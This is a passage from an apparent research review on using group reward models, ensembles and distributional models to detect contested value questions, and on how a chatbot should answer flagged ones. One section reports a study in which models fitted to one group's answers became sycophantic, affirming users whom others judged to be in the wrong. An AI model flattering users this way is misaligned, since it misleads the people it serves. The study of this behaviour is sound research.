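The better signal worked largely by coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that a probability of 0.5 corresponded to only about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, fairly close to the one in six at which review saves most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, sending reviewers the comments with probabilities nearest 50% gave 0.554, worse than chance, while choosing comments by their expected cost gave 0.505. Developers with accurate probabilities would therefore do better to calculate the expected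 cost directly.

Bisharat and colleagues also found that information about disagreement did little to reduce errors. When human moderators handled the 30% of comments their model was least confident about, its decisions on the rest matched the majority label 77.0% of the time. Adding perfect knowledge of how much raters disagreed raised this only to 77.2%.

Both results measure success by errors or costs, so neither shows that disagreement is unimportant. A balanced answer on car-free streets is meant to respect a conflict in which neither side has made an error. Before choosing a signal, a developer needs to decide whether the flag is for reducing errors or costs, or for finding conflicts like this one.

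### Where the sub-questions failed

The advantage of sub-questions shrank sharply in a smaller comparison. On 435 comments that several models had scored, the commercial model's AUROC was 0.61 with sub-questions and 0.56 without, and a general language model's was 0.66 and 0.58. For three specialist toxicity models, sub-questions did worse than ordinary confidence. The AUROC of Google's Perspective, for example, fell from 0.75 to 0.68, though it was trained on the same collection of comments.

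The choice of questions also mattered. Uncertainty about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets had an AUROC of only 0.52. Every possible set of three toxic features did better, with an average of 0.72 and a minimum of 0.67, so having only three questions does not explain the low score.

On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the six toxicity questions also fell to 0.52. Yadav attributes this to a mismatch between the questions and what divided the raters. A chatbot developer adapting the method would therefore need some idea of what people disagree about before writing the questions. Questions about clean air and disabled access might work for a prompt about car-free streets, but they would not transfer to one about religion.

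### Disagreement between models

An ensemble's disagreement is meant to reveal the models' own errors, and there is evidence that it partly does. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five models to predict which of two answers is better and compared their average prediction with a reference label. This average was right 92% of the time in the tenth of cases where the models disagreed least, and 59% in the tenth where they disagreed most. The variance of their predictions detected errors with an AUROC of 0.67. Detecting errors is a different task from finding divided raters, so this figure does not show that an ensemble would beat a distributional model with an AUROC of 0.65.

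Differences between separately developed language models may carry more information about people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human and AI labels in 14 studies and found that language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human coders. It attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or in the labelling instructions. Disagreement between models is therefore a plausible sign of human disagreement, but unclear instructions call for clarification rather than a balanced answer.

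Group reward models could also disagree when two groups interpret a text differently but have no conflict of values. In a dataset of possibly ironic texts that Bisharat and colleagues analysed, men and women labelled nearly the same share ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority labels differed on 26% of the texts. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the rest would be disagreements about what the writer meant.

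### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares reward models trained on different populations. Their human labels also record disagreement regardless of its cause. Yadav acknowledges, for instance, that when raters disagree about a comment, the case may be subtle or some raters may have made a mistake. A proper test would run group reward models, an ensemble and a distributional model on the same prompts and compare their signals with independent human judgements of value conflict.

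The prompts should include many disagreements that are not about values, because otherwise a detector of any disagreement would look like a detector of contested questions. To keep style constant, the researchers would write answers to each prompt that take different positions but match in length, format, tone and complexity. They would also add some answers that deliberately don't match, as controls.

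| Pair of answers | Likely cause of disagreement | Desired signal |
|---|---|---|
| Expand car-free streets, or keep current access, in matching styles | Values | High |
| Expand car-free streets, in 50 words or in 350 | Taste | Low |
| Car-free streets raise shops' takings, or lower them | Facts | Low |
| Two readings of an ambiguous request | Unclear prompt | Low |
| The right boiling point of water, or a wrong one | Error | Low |

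The training pairs need the same control, or the group reward models will learn their raters' tastes along with their views on streets.

About 200 prompts for each cause would be reasonable. With 200 contested and 200 uncontested prompts, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.05. With 50 of each, the margin is about 0.10, which is too wide to distinguish between most of the detectors described here.

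#### Human judgements

The reference labels should come from many people, separate from the raters who train the models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) warns that three raters per item cannot distinguish a real difference from noise. If each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time on an easy comparison, three raters will split in 27% of cases. In a panel of 30, the chance that nine or more make the mistake is about 0.2%. A panel of that size is feasible, since *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs, from people in 30 demographic groups.

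Participants would first read a short statement of the relevant facts, then choose an answer and explain why. They should also be able to accept both answers or express no preference, because some ratings don't reflect an underlying preference (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Some participants would repeat the task later to show how stable their choices are. When raters in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) scored images again after six months, their agreement with their own earlier scores was only 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

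Trained readers would then use the explanations to decide whether each remaining disagreement came from values. They should work independently, without seeing the models' scores. Identifying the cause will be difficult, since *Diverging Preferences* reports only moderate agreement among its researchers when they classified causes. AI judges would not be a safe substitute. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* had three leading models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's written rules, and their agreement was 0.42 on a similar scale.

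Labeling a question contested should also require more than some disagreement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found differing scores in 85.3% of cases where at least two people had rated the same answer on a five-point scale. If all those cases counted as contested, the label would be almost useless for deciding which prompts need special treatment.

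#### Models and scoring

All the reward models should start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs, as in the original procedure. Here they should also have the same total number of ratings. These controls matter because *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found large differences among ten public reward models, even between those trained for similar purposes.

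The comparison would include:

- group reward models, with several training runs for each population
- models trained on random groups of raters, to measure divergence that arises without real populations
- an ensemble trained on everyone's ratings, with as many models as the group approach uses in total
- a distributional reward model
- a simple model trained directly to predict how much raters disagree

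The last is a strong alternative to group reward models. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, a model of this kind predicted disagreement over hate speech with a correlation of 0.47, about as well as two systems that predicted each rater's label separately. If such a model also matched group reward models at finding contested questions, developers would have little reason to build group reward models for detection alone, though group reward models would still show which populations disagree.

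The researchers should calculate two AUROCs for each signal. The first would measure how well the signal separates contested questions from questions on which people agree, and the second how well it separates contested questions from those that divide people for other reasons. A signal that scored 0.80 on the first and 0.50 on the second would detect disagreement but not its cause. The most important test is whether group reward models beat both the distributional model and the random groups on the second AUROC. A final trial on ordinary user prompts would show how many flags are correct when contested questions are rare.

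Researchers could start with two datasets listed by Xu and Jurgens, which contain preferences between chatbot answers and record raters' backgrounds. PRISM covers people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset covers five languages. Researchers would still need new answers with matching styles.

A pilot could use *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness. The dataset also includes the raters' demographic traits and survey answers about their values. However, the raters judged prompts rather than pairs of answers, and they may disagree about harm because they expect different consequences. Group signals could also be weak, since raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. But much of the remaining variation came from differences between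 the prompts themselves.

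## Which populations should the reward models represent?

Developers who want one fixed set of group reward models have to choose the populations before they know what users will ask the chatbot. Drivers and people without a car are sensible populations for a question about car-free streets, but car ownership probably predicts little about people's views on religious schools, eating meat or caring for elderly parents.

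The reward models could represent groups defined by demographic traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, by country, by political or religious identity, or by how similarly people vote. Religion, politics and country look more promising than age or gender. But people disagree a lot within all of these groups, and small samples can make almost any grouping look meaningful.

### Differences between and within groups in PRISM

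PRISM is the main dataset that links raters' identities to conversations about values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and how they wanted AI to behave. Most then held six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something connected to their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

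People's identities only partly predicted what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues tested the links between 22 topics and participants' gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion. About 11% of the links were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people, for example, discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. But people from different backgrounds often asked the same things. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same question, they preferred different answers.

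When the 21 models were ranked by participants' preferences, one ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also gave noisy rankings, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

Disagreement within countries was large too. Americans shown answers from four models chose the most popular model's answer at most 45% of the time. Averages could also hide a minority's losses. A model chosen by 100 white Americans tended to suit the US population slightly better than one chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but it suited non-white people less well.

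PRISM is limited as training data for group reward models because participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups rarely rated the same answers. The Community Alignment Dataset from Zhang and colleagues partly solves this, as it includes 2,582 prompts that each have ratings from at least ten people. It also uses deliberately varied answers, because taking answers from several models, as PRISM did, does not add enough variety. Ten people per prompt are enough to show that opinions vary, but too few to compare several groups.

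### Comparing religion, politics, country and demographic traits

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used PRISM to compare ways of grouping people. They ran nine public reward models on participants' conversations and counted how often each model preferred the same answer as the participant. For each grouping, they then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates. The table gives results for six of their nine groupings.

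| Participants grouped by | Average gap over nine models (percentage points) | Smallest and largest gap | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

Religion produced by far the largest gaps. What participants said they wanted from AI also varied most by religion, location and ethnicity. However, the gap between the most extreme groups tends to be larger when a grouping has many small groups, which may explain why English proficiency has the second-largest average gap but few significant differences. The significance tests also somewhat overstate the evidence, because they treat comparisons as independent even though many came from the same person.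 The gaps measure how unevenly existing reward models serve the groups, which is only indirect evidence of how much the groups disagree.

PRISM does not record political identity, but *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) found religion and political party to be among the more polarised ways of dividing survey respondents. The religious group whose answers were hardest to match differed between surveys, from Protestants in one to agnostics in another, so the most useful populations probably depend on the topic. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that selects traits separately for each question. A developer could similarly train models for several groupings and consult only the relevant ones, but someone would have to decide which are relevant.

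Reward models trained on two political parties' supporters should diverge on the issues that separate the parties, because a party label already summarises a person's opinions on many disputed questions. But comparing these models may miss a moral question that divides both parties internally, such as how much adult children owe their parents. Party labels also rarely carry over from one country to another.

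Countries are easier to record. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English-language social media comments. They used a ratio from *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023):

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and everyone else

A ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Six of the eight world regions had ratios significantly above 1, the highest being 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. But some of this regional agreement may reflect familiarity with the subject rather than values. For instance, one of the comments that most divided the regions was about "trumpers". Grouping people by country also doesn't help with a local question such as car-free streets, because nearly everyone affected lives in the same country.

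The evidence for ordinary demographic traits is weaker. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, who gave a model a separate layer for each category of one trait, such as each age band. This model predicted ratings no better than a model without those layers or one with randomly shuffled groups. The 2026 paper reports that richer combinations of traits do help.

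*Beyond Demographics* (2025) gives a reason to be careful with that result. Its language models seemed to improve when given raters' traits, but only because an unusual combination of traits can identify a single rater. The models learned individual raters' habits and could not apply them to new people with similar traits. A group reward model is supposed to represent people who never rated anything, so developers should test it on raters left out of its training data.

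### Why clusters need separate questions

Grouping people by how they vote, as with the opinion groups behind the 2023 public constitution, avoids guessing which traits matter. But using these groups to find disagreement is circular, because the method separates people who disagree.

Suppose many raters answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. A developer puts everyone with more than five "yes" answers in one cluster and everyone with fewer than five in the other. On an average question, 66% of the first cluster and 34% of the second answered "yes". The clusters look like two groups with different opinions, even though every answer was random. If the raters toss a coin for an eleventh question, both clusters will split evenly.

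Developers should form clusters on one set of questions and measure disagreement on another. If the clusters still disagree on the second set, they reflect something stable about the raters, though this could be one group's preference for short answers.

Grouping raters by something other than their ratings can also avoid the circularity. Davani and colleagues clustered their raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority, and then compared the clusters' ratings of the comments. Raters with similar values did not reliably judge the comments similarly. One of the six clusters had a group association of 1.46, higher than any region's. Another had 0.75, which means its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another, and the other four were close to 1.

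Even with a careful test, disagreement between clusters isn't directly comparable to disagreement between other groups. Clustering methods are designed to produce sharp splits, so clusters will tend to diverge more than countries or age groups on the same question, and each way of grouping would need its own threshold. Clusters also come without names, so developers would have to work out what each one represents before they could explain a flag.

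### Training on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* compared the effect of the choice of population on a trained model with the effects of more technical choices. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the prompts related to gender, and a model without safety filters had written the answers.

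Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. In that case, if women had a 50% chance of giving a high toxicity rating, men would have about a 45% chance.

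The researchers then trained chatbots on the feedback of one group at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and repeated each test on seven base models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the chatbots' answers. Its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

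| Choice | Quality measured | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's feedback or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White participants' feedback or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' feedback or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point rating scale or two-point | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Every rating or only the majority's | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Every rating or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |

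Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's affected toxicity more than twice as much as training on women's feedback instead of men's. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this, because averaging the ratings leaves one label per answer, as majority voting does, yet reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping them all (0.229 compared with 0.242). The result for unanimous ratings is less informative because raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so the filter removed most of the data. A developer who chooses populations carefully but trains each group's model on majority votes could lose much of the benefit.

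Populations could still matter a lot on contested questions despite these averages, because two chatbots with similar average toxicity can give opposite advice on a particular prompt. With an average of 3.1 raters per answer, the study had too little data to show which answers divided men and women. Raters also varied within each group, where agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

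### Whose opinions existing reward models reflect

Developers could avoid collecting new ratings if an existing reward model could judge as a member of a given group when asked. *Reward Model Perspectives* tested this after measuring whose opinions seven public reward models already reflected. For each of 493 US survey questions, it scored every possible answer with each model, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

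The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. How closely a model matched people in general depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

The researcher then added a group identity to the prompt in three ways: a short description of the person, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with its answer. The effect sizes were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the group better without the extra text. A prompt names the group but adds no evidence about what its members think, so the model can only use associations it has already learned, some of which are stereotypes. On one test, two of the models rated a stereotyped sentence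 above one that contradicted the stereotype.

Most of that data dates from 2024, but a more recent reward model also responds to demographic labels in unwanted ways. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used the model to score identical answers to prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, and the scores were systematically higher for the white or male version of the prompt.

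Information about a person's values predicts their preferences better than a label does. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used real answers to the World Values Survey to build profiles of imaginary users, then tested whether models could pick the answer each user would prefer. Accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with a full one, which contained roughly 200 statements about the user's values as well as style preferences. Accuracy exceeded 99% when models saw only the relevant statements, though the test included only items that a strong model could answer correctly with that information. The main difficulty was finding the relevant values among many others. When values and style pointed to different answers, the models tended to follow style, which would be a serious fault in a detector of contested questions.

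### Side effects of fitting a model to a group

Training on a group's answers works better than naming the group in a prompt, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to the training questions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small language models to 13 US groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. On survey questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the models chose a given group's most common answer 29% of the time before training. After DPO on one group's answers, they chose that group's answer 41% of the time and another group's 28% of the time. With a one-line description of the group in the prompt instead of training, the figures were 30% and 28%.

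The same amount of training improved some groups' models more than others'. For example, models trained on women's answers improved about three times as much as those trained on men's. Two group reward models might therefore disagree partly because one has learned its group's preferences less well.

Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. None of the test prompts named a demographic group. In one test, the models replied to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' answers generally affirmed these people more than before training, and models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less. In another test, the researchers challenged the models' answers to factual questions. Models trained on Democrats' answers abandoned fewer correct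 answers than before training, for every base model tested.

Some of these changes may reflect values rather than flattery. A model that has learned one group's views on family duty could reasonably judge a family quarrel differently. But a group's political opinions should make no difference on factual questions. If group reward models learn similar habits, they could disagree because one gives higher scores to warmer or firmer replies. Researchers would still need to check whether reward models have the same problem, since the models trained in the experiment were chatbots.

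### Random groups as a baseline

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacked a comparison with groups formed at random. Developers can use random groups to measure how much models diverge when the populations do not differ:

1. Shuffle the group labels among the raters, keeping each person's ratings together and the group sizes unchanged.
2. Train a reward model on each random group, using the same settings as for the real groups.
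3. Measure the models' divergence on the same prompts and answers.
4. Repeat with new shuffles to see how much the result varies.
5. Count only the real groups' divergence above this baseline.

Suppose reward models of drivers and of people without a car diverge by an average of 0.15 bits on questions about transport, while models of groups from random splits diverge by an average of 0.09 bits. Only the extra 0.06 bits would be evidence that the populations differ. If they didn't differ, the chance of their models diverging more than those from all of 19 random splits would be one in 20.

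Shuffling should reassign people rather than individual ratings. One unusually strict rater may supply hundreds of ratings, and scattering those ratings across the groups would hide the effect of having that person in one group or the other, which would make the baseline too low.

Training so many reward models is expensive, but developers can start with the ratings alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled raters' demographic profiles and recalculated the agreement within and between groups. They suggest having a diverse pool rate the same items in a pilot, then collecting more data from the groups that proved distinct. Choosing the groups that disagree most in a pilot is circular in the same way as clustering, so developers should confirm the result with new raters and new questions.

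Comparing real groups with random ones does not show why the real groups differ, so divergence above the random baseline may still come from taste, such as a preference for longer answers.

### How many raters each group needs

Suppose 30 drivers and 30 people without a car compare the same two answers about car-free streets. Answer A gets 40% of the drivers' votes and 60% of the other group's. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the gap, is

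√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points. The 20-point gap is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors. If both populations were evenly split, samples of this size would still produce a gap of 20 points or more about one time in six. On 1,000 questions of this kind, that would be more than 150 false signs of disagreement.

| Raters per group | Standard error (points) | A 20-point gap, in standard errors | A 10-point gap, in standard errors |
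|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

A reasonable target is enough raters per group to make the true gap 2.8 standard errors, which gives a study about an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. For a single question, that means about 100 raters per group to detect a 20-point gap and about 400 to detect a 10-point gap.

A reward model can work with fewer ratings per question because it learns from many related questions. But if the ratings come from only 30 drivers, the model learns the preferences of those 30, even with thousands of ratings.

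Small samples also weaken some of the most striking examples in the research. In *D3CODE*, a comment about transgender athletes was rated offensive in four regions and not offensive in four others. The study guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment, so several of those regional results could have changed with different raters.

### People whom the groups miss

A population that supplied no ratings cannot make the reward models disagree. If nobody who uses a wheelchair rates answers about car-free streets, the group reward models may agree on a plan that wheelchair users would reject, and the chatbot will treat the question as settled.

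Such gaps are common. PRISM includes only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* underrepresents conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. Zhao and colleagues left out people who leaned towards neither political party and people who were neither male nor female. They also required more than 30 respondents for each group and question. This is a sensible precaution against noise, but it makes the smallest groups the hardest to include.

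Collecting more data cannot fill every gap. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation because the information is sensitive, and did not set recruitment targets for non-binary people because recording this identity is unsafe in many countries. They also did not analyse caste, which matters greatly in some regions and not at all in others. Clusters could help because they do not require anyone to disclose a trait, but only if the raters include enough of the people concerned.

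Most people also belong to several groups, and grouping them by a single trait can hide differences between subgroups. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed how 104 Americans judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Group association did not differ significantly from 1 for men, for women, or for white raters as a whole. But it was 1.26 for white men, who called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, and 0.75 for white women. A reward model trained on all white raters would blend the two groups' judgements. The sample included only nine white men, so the finding needs to be replicated.

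Dividing raters into finer groups soon becomes impractical. Five traits with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, and recruiting 30 raters for each would take more than 30,000 people, about 20 times as many as in PRISM. Developers will usually have to pick a few combinations that plausibly matter to a topic, such as drivers with limited mobility on a question about street access.

### The risk of stereotyping

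A group reward model can easily turn a tendency into a stereotype. If 60% of drivers prefer to keep current access, the model will usually score that answer higher, and a developer may describe it as the drivers' view, which leaves out the other 40%. Zhao and colleagues made a similar simplification when they trained on each group's most common answer, and they warn that the resulting models don't represent the range of opinion within a group. *Demographic Pluralism* avoids reducing each group to one viewpoint by generating several perspectives for it.

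The harm is greater if the chatbot applies the group's view to individuals. A driver who asks about car-free streets may strongly support them, and an answer tailored to drivers would misjudge that person. Developers need group labels for the raters who supply the training data, but the chatbot can detect contested questions by comparing the group models' scores, without knowing or guessing which groups its user belongs to.

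## What answer should a flagged question get?

Even if a flag is correct, and informed residents disagree about car-free streets because of their values, the developer still has to decide how the model should answer a resident who asks about them. The group reward models' scores do not settle this. The developer has at least five options.

| Response | What the resident would receive | Main risk |
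|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | The case for a broad expansion, for exemptions and for current access | A weak position looks as strong as the others |
| Clarifying question | A question about the resident's situation or priorities | The resident has to do more work before getting any help |
| Answer adapted to stated values | A recommendation that follows from a priority the resident has named | The resident hears only what they already believe |
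| Deferral | The relevant facts, with the decision left to the resident or the council | Nobody decides in time |
| Plain answer | One recommendation | The chatbot takes the same side with everyone who asks |

A balanced answer helps a resident who wants to understand the dispute, but it is less useful to one who already understands it and has to return the council's questionnaire tonight.

A clarifying question helps only if the reply would change the answer. It might help to ask whether the resident can walk to the nearest bus stop, but asking which values matter to them probably would not. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's latest rules as favouring an answer that covers all the likely readings of an ambiguous request where possible, with a question when one is needed.

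Adapting an answer to the resident's values is safest when the answer states which values it assumes. A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about an early version of those rules, recommends separating factual claims from value judgements and making recommendations conditional on what the user values. The answer could say that the broad expansion looks better if clean air matters most to the resident, while exemptions or current access look better if door-to-door access does, so the resident can see which assumption the recommendation depends on. It should use only values the resident has stated, because guessing them from other details brings back the risk of stereotyping. A passage of OpenAI's rules that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

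The argument for a plain answer is that many people ask because they want a recommendation, and a friend would give them one. But a friend advises one person, while a chatbot that always recommends keeping current access could influence a whole city's consultation.

### Most flags may be wrong

The right response also depends on how often the flags are correct. Suppose 5% of queries are contested, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 queries, it would flag 40 that are contested and 190 that are not.

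| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not contested | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged queries, or about 17%, are contested. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 4% of the uncontested queries.

Whether this matters depends on the response. Let L be the harm from a one-sided answer to a contested question, and C the harm from an unnecessary balanced answer. Giving balanced answers to all the flagged queries is worthwhile if

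40 × L > 190 × C

so L has to be more than 4.75 times C. For a question about gold and silver necklaces, C is close to zero, since the user only has to read a few more sentences. Sending all 230 queries to human reviewers would be much harder to justify, because 190 people would wait for no reason.

A second check on the flagged queries could help. If it kept 90% of the contested ones and removed 90% of the others, 36 contested and 19 uncontested queries would remain, so about 65% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that the check and the detector make unrelated errors. The gain would be smaller if, for example, both misclassified heated language as a conflict of values.

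### When one group is wrong about the facts

An unnecessary balanced answer is most harmful when the disagreement is about an established fact. Suppose 95% of one population and 5% of another prefer an answer that says the measles vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no such link. The divergence is 0.71 bits, the same as for the firmer division over car-free streets, so no threshold could separate the two cases. A balanced answer would present a false claim as a reasonable position, which might lead a parent to leave a child unvaccinated.

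Here the chatbot should say plainly that the vaccine does not cause autism. It can still be polite and explain how the belief spread. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company clarified in August how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which suggests its earlier rules were somewhat unclear.

Many prompts mix facts with values. Parents who agree that a vaccine is safe may still disagree about whether a school should require it, because they weigh public health against parental choice differently. A good reply would state the safety evidence without hedging and present the arguments for and against the requirement fairly. Some factual questions are also unsettled. If a user asks whether car-free streets reduce shops' revenue, the chatbot should describe how strong the evidence is in each direction, because neither a definite answer nor an appeal to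 differing values would be accurate.

### When a majority would deny a minority's rights

Suppose a country has five populations of equal size, one of them a religious minority, and a user asks whether members of that minority should be allowed to hold public office. In the other four populations, 90% of people prefer an answer that says no, compared with 5% in the minority.

With a reward model for each population, the divergence is 0.41 bits, which is probably enough to flag the question. If the developer has models only for the four majority populations, they all give 0.90 and the divergence is zero. The chatbot would then answer as usual, and if it was trained on those populations' ratings, it would tend to answer no.

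The flag improves on this, but not enough. A balanced answer would present excluding people from office because of their religion as one of several reasonable positions. Deferring to a vote would let the majority that wants to exclude them decide. If equal rights are meant to protect people from majorities, neither the size of the majority nor the amount of disagreement can settle the question.

The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) calls human rights paramount and prohibits using OpenAI's models to facilitate persecution. Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged in the October 2026 version. They clearly forbid a model to help compile a list of officials to dismiss for their religion, but are less clear about what a chatbot should tell someone who only asks whether the dismissals would be right.

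### When waiting does harm

Deferral has consequences because it delays an answer, even though it looks cautious for the AI system not to decide. Suppose an assistant controls the bollards at the end of a car-free street, and an ambulance driver asks it to lower them. Residents may disagree strongly about vehicles on that street, so group reward models could well diverge on the request. Passing it to the council would still be a serious mistake, because the ambulance would have to wait.

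The same can happen in conversation. A user whose friend has taken an overdose may ask whether to call an ambulance against the friend's wishes. The user needs to hear at once that they should call, even though philosophers can argue about autonomy.

Applying part of the 2025 *Model Spec* mechanically to such cases would be unhelpful. OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict. That is sensible when acting could cause irreversible damage, but less so when inaction could. In the same document, OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and an earlier version includes a rule to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

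A better test is whether the action can be reversed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says models should weigh whether an action is reversible and proportionate to its purpose. The assistant can raise the bollards again a minute later, so it should lower them, report afterwards that it did so, and leave any decision to remove them permanently to the council.

### Checking evidence, rights and urgency first

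These cases suggest that a developer should check the evidence, people's rights and the urgency of a request before using divergence to choose the response. The best reason for a separate check is that the group reward models only predict which answer people prefer, and people can prefer a false or unjust answer. The check would also have to cover prompts without a flag, since the question about public office might not get one.

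The objections to this check are substantial. Someone has to decide which facts are established and which rights are beyond dispute, and experts have sometimes been wrong about the facts. Nearly everyone who accepts human rights agrees that members of a religious minority should be able to hold office, but they disagree about abortion, hate speech and whether a religious employer may choose staff by faith. If the check treated one side's view of these issues as settled, it would remove the questions the flag is meant to find. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice because the user receives a confident answer with no sign that anyone disagrees.

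A narrower check would reduce these problems without removing them. It could examine individual claims instead of classifying whole questions, so that a false claim about vaccine safety would not stop the chatbot from giving a balanced account of school requirements. For rights, the developer could start with a short published list, such as equal access to public office, and treat disputes about how rights apply as contested. A public body could review the list. One possible order is:

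1. If delay could cause serious harm, give the safety information or take the smallest reversible step that prevents the harm.
2. Check the factual claims in the prompt and the candidate answers, and correct false ones plainly.
3. Check whether any candidate answer would deny someone a right on the published list.
4. Use divergence, and people's reasons where available, to decide whether the rest of the question is contested.
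5. Choose a balanced answer for someone who wants to understand the dispute, a conditional one for someone who has stated their priorities, and deferral for an action that needs authority.

Most of these steps would not change the answer to the car-free streets question, but the third might. In many countries, disabled people have a legal right to reasonable access, so a plan without exemptions may be unlawful. The chatbot should mention this when it presents the plan, since an account of residents' preferences alone would leave it out.

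### Routing by reasoning and conclusion

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, tested a more systematic way to match actions to disagreements. They propose that people who describe a case similarly but reach different conclusions are probably weighing the same considerations differently, which suggests a conflict of values. If their reasoning also differs, they may have understood the case differently, and more context could help.

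The researchers gave 600 items from a hate-speech dataset to five AI agents. All five used the same language model, but each had a prompt with a different perspective: preventing harm, attending to context, following community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each agent explained its reasoning and decided whether to keep or remove each item. The researchers measured how similar the explanations were by converting them into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. They then sorted the items into four states and assigned an action to each.

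| Agents' reasoning | Agents' decisions | Assigned action | Items | Average human disagreement (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | Decide automatically, but keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Agree | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Disagree | Seek more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Disagree | Send to a human | 76 | 0.78 |

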